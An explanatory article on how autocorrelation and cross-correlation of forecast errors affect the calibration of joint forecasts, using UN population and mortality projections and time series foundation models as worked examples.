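# Autocorrelation and cross-correlation in joint forecasts of many related time series, with multi-population mortality as the main case

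## What a joint forecast says and what calibration means

A joint forecast is a single probability distribution over the future values of several related series at every date of interest. For example, the annual death rates of forty countries over the next thirty years are 1,200 unknown numbers. A joint forecast describes how uncertain each number is and which ones tend to be high or low together. Forecast errors can be correlated over time, as when a country's death rate is above its forecast this year and again next year, or across series, as when neighbouring countries' death rates are above their forecasts in the same year. Forecasters can include or omit either pattern, but for some uses omitting it makes the published probabilities wrong.

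The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) is a large-scale forecast of this kind, with projections of births, deaths and migration for 237 countries and areas up to 2100. For each country, the Division simulates 10,000 possible courses of life expectancy and uses them to publish a central forecast and ranges meant to contain the true value with a probability of 80 or 95 percent. A sample path is one simulated future course of a single series or of all series together. To forecast the population of a region or the world, the Division adds up its countries path by path. The first path for the world is the sum of every country's first path, and so on through 2,000 paths. The spread of the 2,000 totals gives the range for the world.

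A pension insurer with members in many of these countries may want to know the life expectancy of Hungarian men in 2050, which is a question about one country in one year. The model in *Impact of Economic Conditions and Crises on Mortality and its Predictability* gives a 95 percent range of 71.15 to 75.18 years for 2020 and 73.71 to 88.57 years for 2050.

The insurer also needs to know how many pensioners it will have in all its countries together. World population is a similar total, which the United Nations (2024) expects to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The error in a total can be proportionally smaller than the errors in its parts, because a forecast that is too high for one country can offset one that is too low for another. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared past UN and World Bank projections with actual populations and found that, in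 proportion to population, the error for the average country was about eight times the error for the world.

Because a pension runs for decades, the insurer cares more about the average death rate over that period than about the rate in any one year. A lasting slowdown in medical progress changes that average far more than one bad influenza winter does. In a National Research Council example on fertility in the United States, the range for the long-term average needs to be only about 60 percent as wide as the range for single years.

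### Intervals, calibration and sharpness

A marginal forecast is the probability distribution for one series at one future time, taken alone. The two Hungarian ranges are prediction intervals from two marginal forecasts. The coverage of prediction intervals is the share of outcomes that fall inside them, and it should match their stated probability. If only 65 percent of outcomes fall inside a large set of 80 percent intervals, the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

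Calibration extends the same idea to every probability in the forecast. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004) write in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* that events to which the forecaster assigns probability *p* should occur with relative frequency *p*. So nobody can judge calibration from one outcome. Hungarian men's life expectancy in 2050 will fall either inside or outside the interval, and either result is compatible with a true probability of 95 percent that it falls inside.

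A forecast can be calibrated and still not be much use. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, show this with two imaginary weather forecasters. Each day nature draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the day's outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The "ideal" forecaster knows μ and issues that second distribution. The "climatological" forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Over many days, the 80 percent intervals of both contain 80 percent of the outcomes. But the ideal forecaster's interval is 2.56 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is 3.62, so the ideal forecast is more useful to anyone making a decision. This narrowness is called sharpness. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as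 possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can produce a sharp forecast by being overconfident.

### Why marginal forecasts do not fix the joint forecast

Suppose that life expectancy in countries A and B in 2050 can turn out only one year above the central forecast or one year below it, with equal probability. That is a complete marginal forecast for each country. At least three joint forecasts agree with both:

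| Outcome in 2050 | Errors unrelated | Errors always alike | Errors always opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries above | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| A above, B below | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| A below, B above | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Both countries below | 25% | 50% | 0% |

In every column, country A comes out above its forecast half the time, and so does country B. Let *q* be the probability that both come out above. Then the probability that only A is above is ½ − *q*, the probability that only B is above is also ½ − *q*, and the probability that both are below is *q*. Any *q* from 0 to ½ is possible, so there are infinitely many such columns. If an insurer pays pensions in both countries and fails when people in both live longer than forecast, its probability of failure is *q*, and the two marginal forecasts can't narrow that range. The table also applies to one country in two different years.

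A forecaster who says nothing about *q* has not avoided the choice. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, discuss this for time series foundation models, neural networks trained on very many series that forecast new ones without refitting. Many of these models supply marginal forecasts only. A user who wants sample paths and draws every value independently, they point out, "imposes one particular coupling", the first column of the table. Their experiment makes the separation between marginals and coupling exact. For each series and each future date they fix a set of sample values, say 100 of them, and let the competing methods change only which value goes into which path. Every marginal forecast stays identical down to the last digit, while the futures built from them differ. (The part of a joint distribution that does the coupling is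 its copula.)

Official high and low scenarios are at the other extreme. A high scenario puts fertility at its upper value in every year, and in every country if the forecast covers several. The National Research Council objects that this assumes perfect correlation, which historical data contradict.

The choice of coupling can change published forecasts considerably. *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions* first forecasts Italy's population by treating men and women as independent in both mortality and migration. It then imposes a correlation of 0.8 between the sexes and keeps all the marginal inputs the same. The width of the interval for total population in 2050 increases from 12.9 million people to 15.7 million.

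So a joint forecast needs a notion of calibration that goes beyond its marginals. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues, 2026) uses one based on a rule that turns all the series into one number, such as their mean. The joint forecast implies a probability distribution for that number, which can be checked for calibration in the ordinary sense. The result may depend on the rule. A rule that looks only at country A checks a marginal forecast, but if the rule takes the mean, the result also depends on the coupling between the series.

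In *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations*, Fosdick and Raftery (2012) examined a UN fertility model whose intervals for single countries had roughly the right coverage. They used the model, with independent errors between countries, to forecast average births per woman in the UN's 22 world regions between 1990 and 2010, and the 80 percent intervals contained 68 percent of the regional outcomes. To correct this, they added correlations between the countries' errors without changing the size of each country's error, which leaves every marginal forecast unchanged.

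### Three correlations

The correlation between two quantities is a number from −1 to 1. It is positive if they tend to lie above their averages together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. In what follows the quantities are forecast errors, meaning the outcome minus the central forecast. Here are invented errors for four countries over eight years, in tenths of a year of life expectancy:

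| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | +3 | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Country B | +2 | +3 | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Country C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Country D | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

**Autocorrelation** is the correlation between errors of the same series at different times. Country A's errors average zero, so their autocorrelation from one year to the next is the sum of the products of consecutive errors (23) divided by the sum of the squared errors (36), or 0.64. This reflects the way errors in the row keep the same sign for years. Errors in real forecasts show about this much persistence. The National Research Council's simple model of the errors in UN fertility forecasts for industrial countries has an autocorrelation of 0.626 from one five-year period to the next. Under that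 model, an error of half a child per woman is followed on average by an error of 0.31 in the next period and 0.20 in the one after.

**Same-time cross-correlation** is the correlation between the errors of different series at the same time. For A and B, the products of their errors in each year add up to 32, and dividing by 36 again gives 0.89. Correlations are generally much weaker in population forecasts. For past UN forecasts of population growth, the National Research Council estimated an average correlation of 0.15 between countries in the same region, across ten regions. The estimates ranged from 0.01 in the Middle East to 0.50 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, where one political collapse affected many countries at once.

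**Lagged cross-correlation** is the correlation between one series now and another series later. Countries C and D have a same-time correlation of zero, but D's error each year equals C's error of the year before. Their lagged correlation is therefore 1, and a forecaster who has just seen C's error knows what D's will be next year. A lagged correlation alone does not show that one country leads the other, because it can also arise when two countries share errors that persist from year to year. Neither A nor B leads, yet A's error in one year and B's in the next have a correlation of 0.67 for this reason, and the figure is the same with B first and A second.

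### Correlated series and correlated errors

The width of an interval in a joint forecast depends on the correlation between forecast errors, not the correlation between the series themselves. Death rates in rich countries have fallen together for decades, so the correlation between two of these series is close to 1, and using that number in the forecast would usually be a mistake.

Imagine two countries in which life expectancy rises by 0.2 years annually, with independent yearly fluctuations of about 0.2 years around the trend. Over thirty years the two series have a correlation of about 0.99, nearly all of it due to the trend. A forecaster who expects a gain of 0.2 years annually gets the trend right and misses only the fluctuations, so the errors have no correlation at all. Suppose instead that progress slows to 0.1 years annually in both countries while the forecaster sticks to 0.2.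 After twenty years both outcomes lie about two years below the forecast. If *m* is the common trend, *m̂* the forecaster's estimate of it and *u* a country's own fluctuation, each country's error is

error = (*m* − *m̂*) + *u*.

The term in brackets is the same for both countries and is the only source of correlation between their errors. It depends on how well the forecaster predicts the trend, not on how strong the trend is.

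The National Research Council argues in Appendix F of its book that the correlations that matter are those "in the prediction errors, not in the processes themselves". Its example is European fertility. Most forecasters at the time expected the low birth rates to last. If they were wrong, they would probably be wrong in the same direction for every country in Europe. The appendix adds that errors of judgment may be similar across a region, so part of the correlation can come from the forecaster's own habits. Two agencies that forecast the same forty countries by different methods can therefore have different error correlations. Each agency has to estimate its own from the errors in its past forecasts, or in its model's predictions of past data, because past death rates alone don't show them.

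The UN Population Division currently adds correlations between countries to its fertility forecasts, using Fosdick and Raftery's method, to capture what its main model misses. It adds none to its life expectancy forecasts because it considers them unnecessary under its approach. That may be right for the slow common rise in life expectancy, which the model already includes in each country's forecast. It is harder to accept for a shock like COVID-19, which lowered life expectancy across much of the world at once and which no forecast made in 2019 included. The Division excluded the pandemic years from the data it used to fit the model.

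Including every correlation as a precaution is hard because there is little data for estimating each one. The 237 countries and areas form 27,966 pairs, and Fosdick and Raftery had at most eleven five-year periods from which to estimate the correlation for any one pair. A forecaster therefore needs to know which forecasts require a model to include the correlation over time, which require the correlation between series, and which require neither.

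## How correlation over time affects forecast intervals

If a model ignores autocorrelation, its forecast interval for each single year is wrong. If the model's marginal forecast for each year is calibrated, but the forecaster combines the years as though their errors were unrelated, only forecasts of quantities that span several years are wrong, such as totals, averages and sample paths.

### Intervals for single years

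Suppose a country's life expectancy follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the next year starts from the new level, so each shock has a permanent effect. The forecast error *h* years ahead is then the sum of *h* shocks. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation σ, their variances add up to *h*σ², so the error has a standard deviation of σ√*h*. With σ = 0.2 years and a known drift, the 95 percent interval is the central forecast ± 0.39 years one year ahead and ± 1.96 years 25 years ahead.

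Another forecaster fits a straight line to fifty years of the same history, which looks nearly straight, and treats each year's distance from the line as independent noise. The distances of a random walk from its best-fitting line have an average variance of about *n*σ²/15 over *n* years, which gives a standard deviation of 0.37 years here. The resulting 95 percent interval extends about 0.72 years either side of the line. Allowing for uncertainty in the line in the usual way widens this only to 0.80 by year 25 of the forecast, less than half of what the random walk requires. The line also may not pass through the latest observed value, so the forecast may start out wrong, and fewer than half of the outcomes 25 years ahead will fall inside the interval.

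Part of the problem is that the forecaster has overestimated how precisely the fifty years of data determine the trend. Fifty independent observations around a line would determine its slope very precisely, but in a random walk, a few large shocks near the start or the end can tilt the whole fitted line. The true standard error of the slope is then nearly nine times what the standard formula gives.

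This mistake is easy to make with real mortality data. The yearly index of American mortality from 1900 to 1989 is remarkably straight, even through the arrival of antibiotics and AIDS, but Lee and Lawrence Carter still forecast it as a random walk with drift (Lee 2004, *Quantifying Our Ignorance*).

Some errors fade over time, as in a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), where each error is a fraction φ of the previous error plus a new shock. The correlation between errors *k* periods apart is φ to the power *k*, and the intervals widen for a while and then level off. *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts* (2000), a chapter of the National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion*, uses this model for the fertility errors already mentioned, with φ = 0.626 and a shock variance of 0.063. If the error starts from zero, the 95 percent interval extends 0.49 children per woman either side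 of the forecast in the first five-year period, 0.58 in the second and 0.61 in the third, and never exceeds 0.63. A random walk with the same shocks would reach 1.56 after ten periods.

The forecaster has to decide whether errors fade or accumulate, and over fifty years this choice changes the interval's width by a factor of about 2.5. In past UN and World Bank forecasts for all countries, the National Research Council found an average absolute error in national fertility of 0.34 children per woman at the start, 0.57 after 10 years and 0.80 after 25. For life expectancy, the errors were 1.8, 3.0 and 4.3 years. Both errors grew by about 40 percent between year 10 and year 25, so they continued to accumulate, but more slowly than in a pure random walk, where they would have grown by 58 percent.

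### Totals and averages over several years

Now suppose that the interval for every single year is right. Each of *h* yearly errors has standard deviation σ, and errors *k* years apart have correlation φ to the power *k*. The variance of their sum is the sum of all their variances and covariances. There are *h* variances. For each gap *k* there are *h* − *k* pairs of years, and each pair counts twice:

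variance of the sum = σ² × [*h* + 2 × Σ (*h* − *k*) φᵏ], with *k* running from 1 to *h* − 1.

Under independence, only the first term, *h*, remains, so dividing the bracket by *h* gives the factor by which autocorrelation multiplies the variance. As *h* grows, this factor approaches 1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …), which equals (1 + φ)/(1 − φ).

With φ = 0.7 and ten years, the bracket is 10 + 31.55 = 41.55, so the sum has a standard deviation of 6.45σ. A forecaster who assumes independence uses √10 × σ = 3.16σ, which is too small by a factor of 2.04. The resulting 95 percent interval extends only 1.96/2.04 = 0.96 true standard deviations either side of the forecast, and contains 66 percent of outcomes if the errors are normally distributed. The same holds for the ten-year average, because dividing by ten scales both standard deviations equally.

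A longer period doesn't help. The long-run factor for φ = 0.7 is 1.7/0.3 = 5.67, so the true standard deviation ends up 2.38 times the independent one and coverage falls towards 59 percent. For ten years and other values of φ, the results are:

| Correlation from one year to the next (φ) | True standard deviation of the ten-year sum | Ratio to the independent one | Outcomes inside a supposed 95% interval |
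|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.94σ | 0.61 | 99.9% |
| 0 | 3.16σ | 1.00 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 4.16σ | 1.32 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 6.45σ | 2.04 | 66% |
| 0.9 | 8.53σ | 2.70 | 53% |
| 1 | 10.00σ | 3.16 | 46% |

Negative autocorrelation makes an interval that assumes independence too wide, because the errors partly cancel. It would arise if, for instance, a severe influenza winter mostly killed people who would otherwise have died the year after, so that a year of low mortality tended to follow one of high mortality. With φ = −0.5, the interval is about 1.6 times as wide as it needs to be, and an insurer relying on it would hold more capital than the risk requires.

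The long-run factor also affects how precisely past data estimate the mean, because the mean of past values is an average of autocorrelated numbers. In a long series, *n* observations estimate the mean about as precisely as *n*(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. With φ = 0.7, fifty years of data give about the same precision as nine independent observations.

Correlation over time seriously limits what researchers can learn about forecast errors from old forecasts. The UN has made world projections since the 1950s, and the National Research Council could follow errors over at most 45 years or so, which is nine five-year periods. If φ is 0.626, those nine periods contain about as much information on the average error as three independent ones. The Council used four UN forecasts, from 1973, 1980, 1984 and 1994, and warned that forecasts made in the same year tend to share errors, as do forecasts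 for the same year. One remedy it describes is to apply a naive rule, such as "fertility stays where it is", to past data, because a researcher can start such a rule in any year. But the extra starting points all draw on the same history, and the naive rule's errors are usually larger than those of real forecasts.

### Assuming perfect correlation

Some probabilistic forecasts have treated errors as perfectly correlated over time, as official high and low scenarios do. In the 1990s the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria asked experts for high and low values of future fertility, mortality and migration in 13 world regions, with the range meant to cover about 90 percent of possible futures. IIASA then simulated futures by shifting a whole trajectory up or down by a random multiple. The National Research Council objected that all the simulated trajectories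 were parallel, so none could include a fluctuation such as a baby boom followed by a bust.

If the range for each single year is right, assuming perfect correlation over time makes the range for the long-run average too wide, because errors in different years never cancel. In Lee's forecast of United States fertility, the 95 percent range for a single year in the distant future is 0.8 to 3.0 children per woman. The range for the average along each simulated path is 1.4 to 2.6, which is 55 percent as wide and close to the 60 percent that the National Research Council took from earlier work by Lee. Perfect correlation would make the figure 100 percent, and independent errors over fifty years would make it only 14 percent. The AR(1) formula gives 56 percent for fifty years if φ is 0.9, about the value that Tuljapurkar, Lee and Li (2004) expect for human fertility in *Random Scenario Forecasts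 Versus Stochastic Forecasts*.

A single fixed range therefore cannot serve both purposes. A range of 1.4 to 2.6 is right for the long-run average but far too narrow for single years, which matter to anyone planning schools.

The effect on published forecasts is harder to establish. IIASA's 95 percent interval for world population in 2050 ran from 8.1 to 11.9 billion, about 30 percent wider than the Council's. The Council suggests that the difference may be due to the parallel trajectories, to IIASA's projecting regions instead of countries, or both.

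Perfect correlation over time doesn't guarantee a wide forecast interval either. Tuljapurkar and colleagues forecast the population of the United States from 1997 to 2096 in two ways. In one, each simulated future draws a fertility level for 2096, using the official high and low values of 2.2 and 1.6 to set the spread, and moves towards it in a straight line. In the other, fertility fluctuates from year to year according to a model fitted to data from 1933 to 1996. The straight-line version gave a much narrower range for total population, even though its errors never cancel, because the official fertility range was far smaller than the variation in the historical data. This difference outweighed the effect of the correlation. Deviations also last longer in the straight-line version. For the ratio of people over 65 to people of working age, the correlation along a path is still nearly 0.8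 after 90 years, while in the fluctuating version it falls to about 0.3 within 25 years.

By 2001, IIASA's forecasters had added a random component to their trajectories. Goldstein's *Simpler Probabilistic Population Forecasts* shows that, under certain assumptions, suitably calibrated scenarios can approximate the intervals of a full simulation for population size and age structure. The ten-year example suggests how this works. With φ = 0.7, a constant error with a standard deviation of 0.645σ gives exactly the right distribution for the ten-year total, but the wrong distribution for each single year and for totals over five or thirty years. A forecaster would therefore have to recalibrate the scenario for every quantity of interest.

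### Shuffling the sample paths

Anyone with sample paths can test directly whether correlation over time matters. Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) did this for DeepAR, an early neural forecasting model at Amazon. DeepAR draws a value for the first week, feeds it back into the network, draws the second week's value given the first, and continues until the path is complete. To forecast total sales over nine weeks, a user sums each path and looks at the spread of the totals.

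The test shuffled a forecast of weekly sales for 39,700 Amazon products by randomly reassigning each week's values among the forecast paths. This kept each week's distribution the same but removed the correlation between weeks. Calibration for single weeks therefore did not change, but calibration for the nine-week total became worse, and the error score for the total's 90th percentile rose by 10 percent.

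Choi and colleagues also kept every marginal forecast fixed, but they started with independent values and added correlation between neighbouring dates, using the AR(1) pattern with φ estimated from each task's history. They tested this on three current foundation models, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. Over 14 forecasting tasks with 100 paths each, the added correlation improved the score for the overall mean of the future values by 10 percent. A fixed high value of φ recovered much of the improvement in how well the paths reproduced differences between dates, so for these tasks, assuming some persistence seems to matter more than estimating it precisely.

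The score for the largest future value improved even more, by 25 percent. Independent draws from positively correlated errors make a ten-year total look too certain and an extreme year look too likely. Suppose that each of ten yearly 95 percent intervals is correct, so that the outcome has a 2.5 percent chance of lying above the upper limit in any one year. The chance that this happens at least once in the ten years is 22 percent if the errors are independent, but still 2.5 percent if they are perfectly correlated. Independent draws also understate the chance that all ten outcomes stay inside their intervals, which is 60 percent under independence and 95 percent under perfect correlation.

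In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) surveyed published foundation models and found that two-thirds produce only a single best guess or a separate distribution for each date. To calculate the probability of losing more than 5 percent over five days from separate distributions, a risk manager has to assume how the days are related.

The easiest assumption to add is independence between time steps. Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, show that this assumption produces jagged paths unlike real series, and they replace it with an AR(1) copula. *PathFM* (2026) describes a model that avoids the problem by generating whole paths directly.

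### Foundation models over long horizons

In long forecasts, even the intervals for single dates can be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested the calibration of five foundation models on six datasets, including hourly counts of online reviews, blood glucose readings and daily crime reports. It compared nine stated probability levels, from 10 to 90 percent, with the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast value for each level. For forecasts of 64 steps, the average gap was mostly around 5 percentage points or less, and the models were not systematically too confident or too cautious. The exception was monthly patent counts, with a gap of 15 to 26 points. Two older methods, ARIMA and N-BEATS, did worse on nearly every dataset.

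The results for 256 steps were worse. Many foundation models can forecast only a limited block of future values at once. To go further, they have to forecast the next block from their own forecasts, as if those were data. All the models that did this were overconfident at 256 steps.

The simplest version, which feeds back only the median of each block, makes the forecast intervals for a random walk too narrow. Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM extend their forecasts this way. Suppose a model forecasts a random walk perfectly in blocks of 64 steps, and each step has standard deviation σ. At step 65, the model treats the median for step 64 as an observed value, so its interval is as narrow as the one for step 1, although the true standard deviation is now about eight times as large. At step 256, the end of the fourth block, the model gives a standard deviation of 8σ when the true one is 16σ, so its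 95 percent interval contains only 67 percent of outcomes.

Adler and colleagues compared two methods of carrying uncertainty from one block of forecast steps to the next. The "branching" method, from the model Moirai 2.0, continues the forecast separately from each of nine percentiles and then condenses the results back to nine. The "trajectory" method, from the model Toto, draws random values and feeds them back into the model, repeating this 100 times to get 100 possible futures. Trajectories were generally better calibrated. Longer blocks also improved calibration, especially with branching. With blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes that fell inside the branching method's intervals was often at least 15 percentage points below the stated level. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast 256 steps without feeding anything back, tended to be better calibrated and showed no significant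 bias towards overconfidence.

Trajectories remain overconfident partly because the trajectory method draws each of the 64 values in a block independently, from a separate distribution for each step. The block that goes back into the model is therefore too jagged, and its average varies too little between trajectories because independent errors cancel. A model that relies on the recent average will then produce futures that are too similar. Ignoring the correlation within a block at first affects only totals and paths, but this feedback also makes later intervals for single dates too narrow. Adler and colleagues expect this bias to be larger for longer blocks, but longer blocks did better in their experiments, so the build-up of small errors over many short blocks was probably the bigger problem.

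The good results at 64 steps also don't show whether intervals for totals over several steps are reliable, because the study checked each future step separately, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out. A model could pass that test at every step even if its errors had a correlation of 0.7 from one step to the next. If a user then drew the value for each step independently, the 95 percent intervals for ten-step totals would contain only 66 percent of outcomes.

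## How correlation between series affects totals, differences and joint events

Suppose an insurer pays pensions in 50 countries, and its forecast interval for each country in each year is right. Correlation between the countries' errors does not change these intervals, but it affects every quantity that involves two or more countries. If the errors are positively correlated and the forecaster treats them as independent, the interval for a total is too narrow, the interval for a difference is too wide, and the forecast probability that several countries pass a high threshold together is too low.

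### Totals and averages

Give each country *i* a weight *wᵢ*, such as its number of pensioners, and let its error have a standard deviation of σᵢ. Write ρᵢⱼ for the same-time cross-correlation between the errors of countries *i* and *j*. Then

variance of the weighted total = Σ *wᵢ*²σᵢ² + 2 × Σ *wᵢwⱼ*ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ,

where the second sum includes each pair of countries once. For 50 countries the first sum has 50 terms and the second has 1,225, so correlations that look negligible pair by pair can dominate the result.

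If all *N* countries have the same weight and standard deviation, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²/*N* × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/*N*, so the bracket is the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance. With 50 countries and a correlation of 0.1, it equals 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the true standard deviation is √5.9 = 2.43 times the one calculated assuming independence. A 95 percent interval calculated on that assumption extends only 0.81 true standard deviations either side of the forecast and contains 58 percent of outcomes if the errors are normally distributed. Yet a correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice, because one country's error accounts for only 1 percent of the variance of another's.

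The table gives the share of outcomes inside a supposed 95 percent interval for the average:

| Number of series | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 94% | 89% |
| 10 | 93% | 84% | 60% |
| 50 | 84% | 58% | 30% |
| 200 | 62% | 33% | 16% |

Unlike the factor for an AR(1) model, which levels off, this one keeps growing, because each new country is correlated with all the others.

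Correlation also limits how much an insurer can reduce its risk by spreading its business across countries. The variance of the average over *N* countries is σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]. Adding countries reduces only the second term, so the variance can't fall below ρ times that of one country. If ρ is 0.1, expanding from 50 countries to 200 reduces the standard deviation from 0.34σ to 0.32σ, while an insurer that assumes independence expects it to halve, from 0.14σ to 0.07σ. The lower limit is the variance of the error that all countries share, such as a misjudged common trend, which averaging doesn't remove.

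Negative correlations make the total more certain than independence would, but there is a limit to how negative they can be on average. Since a variance can't be negative, a correlation common to all pairs of *N* series can't be below −1/(*N* − 1), which is about −0.02 for 50 countries. Net migration is at this limit in the sense that its world total is certain to be zero, because every emigrant from one country is an immigrant in another. The forecast errors therefore cancel exactly if the forecasts also sum to zero.

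### Differences

The variance of a difference between two series has a minus sign where the variance of a sum has a plus:

variance of (A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

Wrongly assuming that two series are independent can make a forecast interval too wide or too narrow, depending on the quantity being forecast. If each series has a standard deviation of σ and their correlation is 0.8, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.63σ. Independence would make it 1.41σ, so the interval for the gap would be 2.24 times as wide as it should be. An insurer that hedges its pensions with a contract tied to another country's death rates would therefore overestimate its remaining risk if it assumed independence. For the sum of the same two series, assuming independence makes the interval too narrow, and a nominal 95 percent interval contains 86 percent of outcomes.

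The UN Population Division avoids this problem for men and women by forecasting female life expectancy and the gap between the sexes, then subtracting the gap to get male life expectancy. Suppose that for some future year the errors in the female and gap forecasts are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 1.5 years. The male forecast then has a standard deviation of √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5 years, and its errors have a correlation of 2/2.5 = 0.8 with the female ones. Someone who had only the published male and female intervals and treated the errors as independent would calculate a standard deviation of √(4 + 6.25) ≈ 3.2 years for the gap, more than twice the true value.

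Population growth also includes a difference, births minus deaths. In UN forecasts from 1970 to 1995, the National Research Council found that errors in birth rates and death rates had a correlation of 0.75 in Northern America and −0.63 in Europe. If both errors are equally large, their combined effect on growth is half as large in Northern America, and 28 percent larger in Europe, as it would be if the errors were independent. For the world, the correlation was close to zero. The Council could not explain why the regions differed so much, so it is risky to project these correlations into the future.

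### Joint events

A health ministry may want to know how likely it is that two neighbouring countries have exceptionally high mortality in the same year, so that neither can help the other. Suppose each country has a 10 percent chance of passing its own threshold. If the forecast errors are independent, the probability that both pass is 1 percent. If the errors follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, it is 5.6 percent. Given that one country passes its threshold, the chance that the other does too is then 56 percent, compared with 10 percent under independence.

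Ignoring the correlation produces a larger relative error for rarer events. With one-in-a-hundred thresholds, the probability that both countries pass is 0.01 percent under independence and 0.38 percent with a correlation of 0.8. A forecaster who assumes independence therefore understates the probability by a factor of 38, compared with 5.6 in the previous example. Some copulas make joint extremes even more common than the normal distribution does at the same correlation.

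Higher correlation instead lowers the chance that at least one country passes its threshold, just as higher autocorrelation lowers the chance of at least one extreme year in a single series. If two countries each have a one-in-ten chance of passing their thresholds, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent under independence and 14 percent with a correlation of 0.8.

### Correlation in past UN forecasts

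The National Research Council's *Estimating Expected Errors from Past Errors* (2000) uses the errors in past UN population forecasts to model future errors. In this model, a country's growth rate can differ from its forecast because the forecaster misjudged the current rate, because the trend gradually drifted from the one assumed, or because a war or famine disturbed a single year. A misjudged starting rate affects every later year, and errors from drift build up from year to year. The variance of the population error therefore grows in proportion to the forecast's length for single-year shocks, to its square for a misjudged starting rate, and to its cube for drift.

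The Council divided the world into ten regions and assumed one correlation for all pairs of countries within a region and none between regions. The estimates within regions averaged 0.15 and reached 0.50 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The Council chose 0.375 for its main results because it saw no reason to expect political upheavals like the Soviet breakup to become rarer.

The choice of correlation within regions matters little for the world total. With a correlation of 0.15, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for world population after 50 years is 12.3 percent above the median, compared with 14.8 percent for a correlation of 0.50.

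Correlation between regions matters more, because most pairs of countries are in different regions. The Council calculated that a correlation of 0.1 between regions would make the uncertainty about the world total 25 to 30 percent larger, and that 0.2 would make it about 50 percent larger. For 2050, a correlation of 0.1 widens the 95 percent interval from 8.2–10.5 billion people to 7.9–10.9 billion. The formula above gives an increase of 38 percent for ten equal regions with the same correlation. The Council's figure is smaller because the regions are very unequal in size. South Asia and China together have 42 percent of the forecast world population in 2050.

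The available data can't distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero, because persistent errors leave few independent observations. In a separate comparison of seven large regions, the National Research Council found a median correlation of 0.08 in forecasts since 1970 and 0.29 in forecasts from 1950 to 1965. Theory doesn't determine the sign of the correlation either, because unexpected migration from one region to another produces errors of opposite sign, while a misjudged worldwide trend in fertility or mortality produces errors of the same sign.

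The Council used a correlation of 0.1 for its final world interval. Leaving out the correlation because the data can't confirm it would mean assuming that it is exactly zero, which the data can't confirm either. A 95 percent interval calculated with zero correlation contains only about 88 percent of outcomes if the true value is 0.1, while an interval calculated with 0.1 is about a quarter wider than necessary if the true value is zero.

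### Adding up high variants

The UN's traditional high variant for the world is the sum of every country's high variant. If all errors are perfectly correlated, every ρᵢⱼ in the variance formula is 1, and the standard deviation of the total is the sum of the countries' standard deviations. The upper ends of the countries' intervals add up to the upper end of the interval for the total only in this case.

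Suppose that each of 50 equal countries has a correct 95 percent interval of plus or minus 10 percent. Adding the upper ends and the lower ends separately gives plus or minus 10 percent for the total. The correct interval for the total is plus or minus 3.4 percent if the countries' errors have a correlation of 0.1, and plus or minus 1.4 percent if they are independent.

The Council compared the UN's high-low ranges with its own 95 percent intervals for forecasts 50 years ahead. Each figure below adds the percentage above the central forecast to the percentage below it, and for countries and regions it is the median:

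| | Council's 95% interval | UN high-low range |
|---|---|---|
| 13 large countries | 73% | 31% |
| 10 regions | 45% | 32% |
| World | 22% | 32% |

The Council's intervals narrow at each level of aggregation from countries to the world because errors partly cancel. The UN's range stays almost the same, so it is far too narrow for most countries and too wide for the world, and no single probability describes it at both levels.

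Past forecasts show the same pattern. The Council checked nine rounds of UN projections published since 1960 against the actual populations from 1965 to 1995. The high-low range for the world contained the actual figure in 70 percent of cases. The range for individual regions did so in less than 20 percent of five-year projections and 40 percent of projections of 20 years or more.

High variants also combine several unlikely assumptions. If a forecaster sets fertility and migration at the upper ends of their 95 percent intervals and mortality at the lower end of its interval, each has a 2.5 percent chance of turning out more extreme than assumed. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 64,000. The UN's low variant had world population falling after 2040, but population fell between 2030 and 2050 in only 9 of the Council's 10,000 simulated paths.

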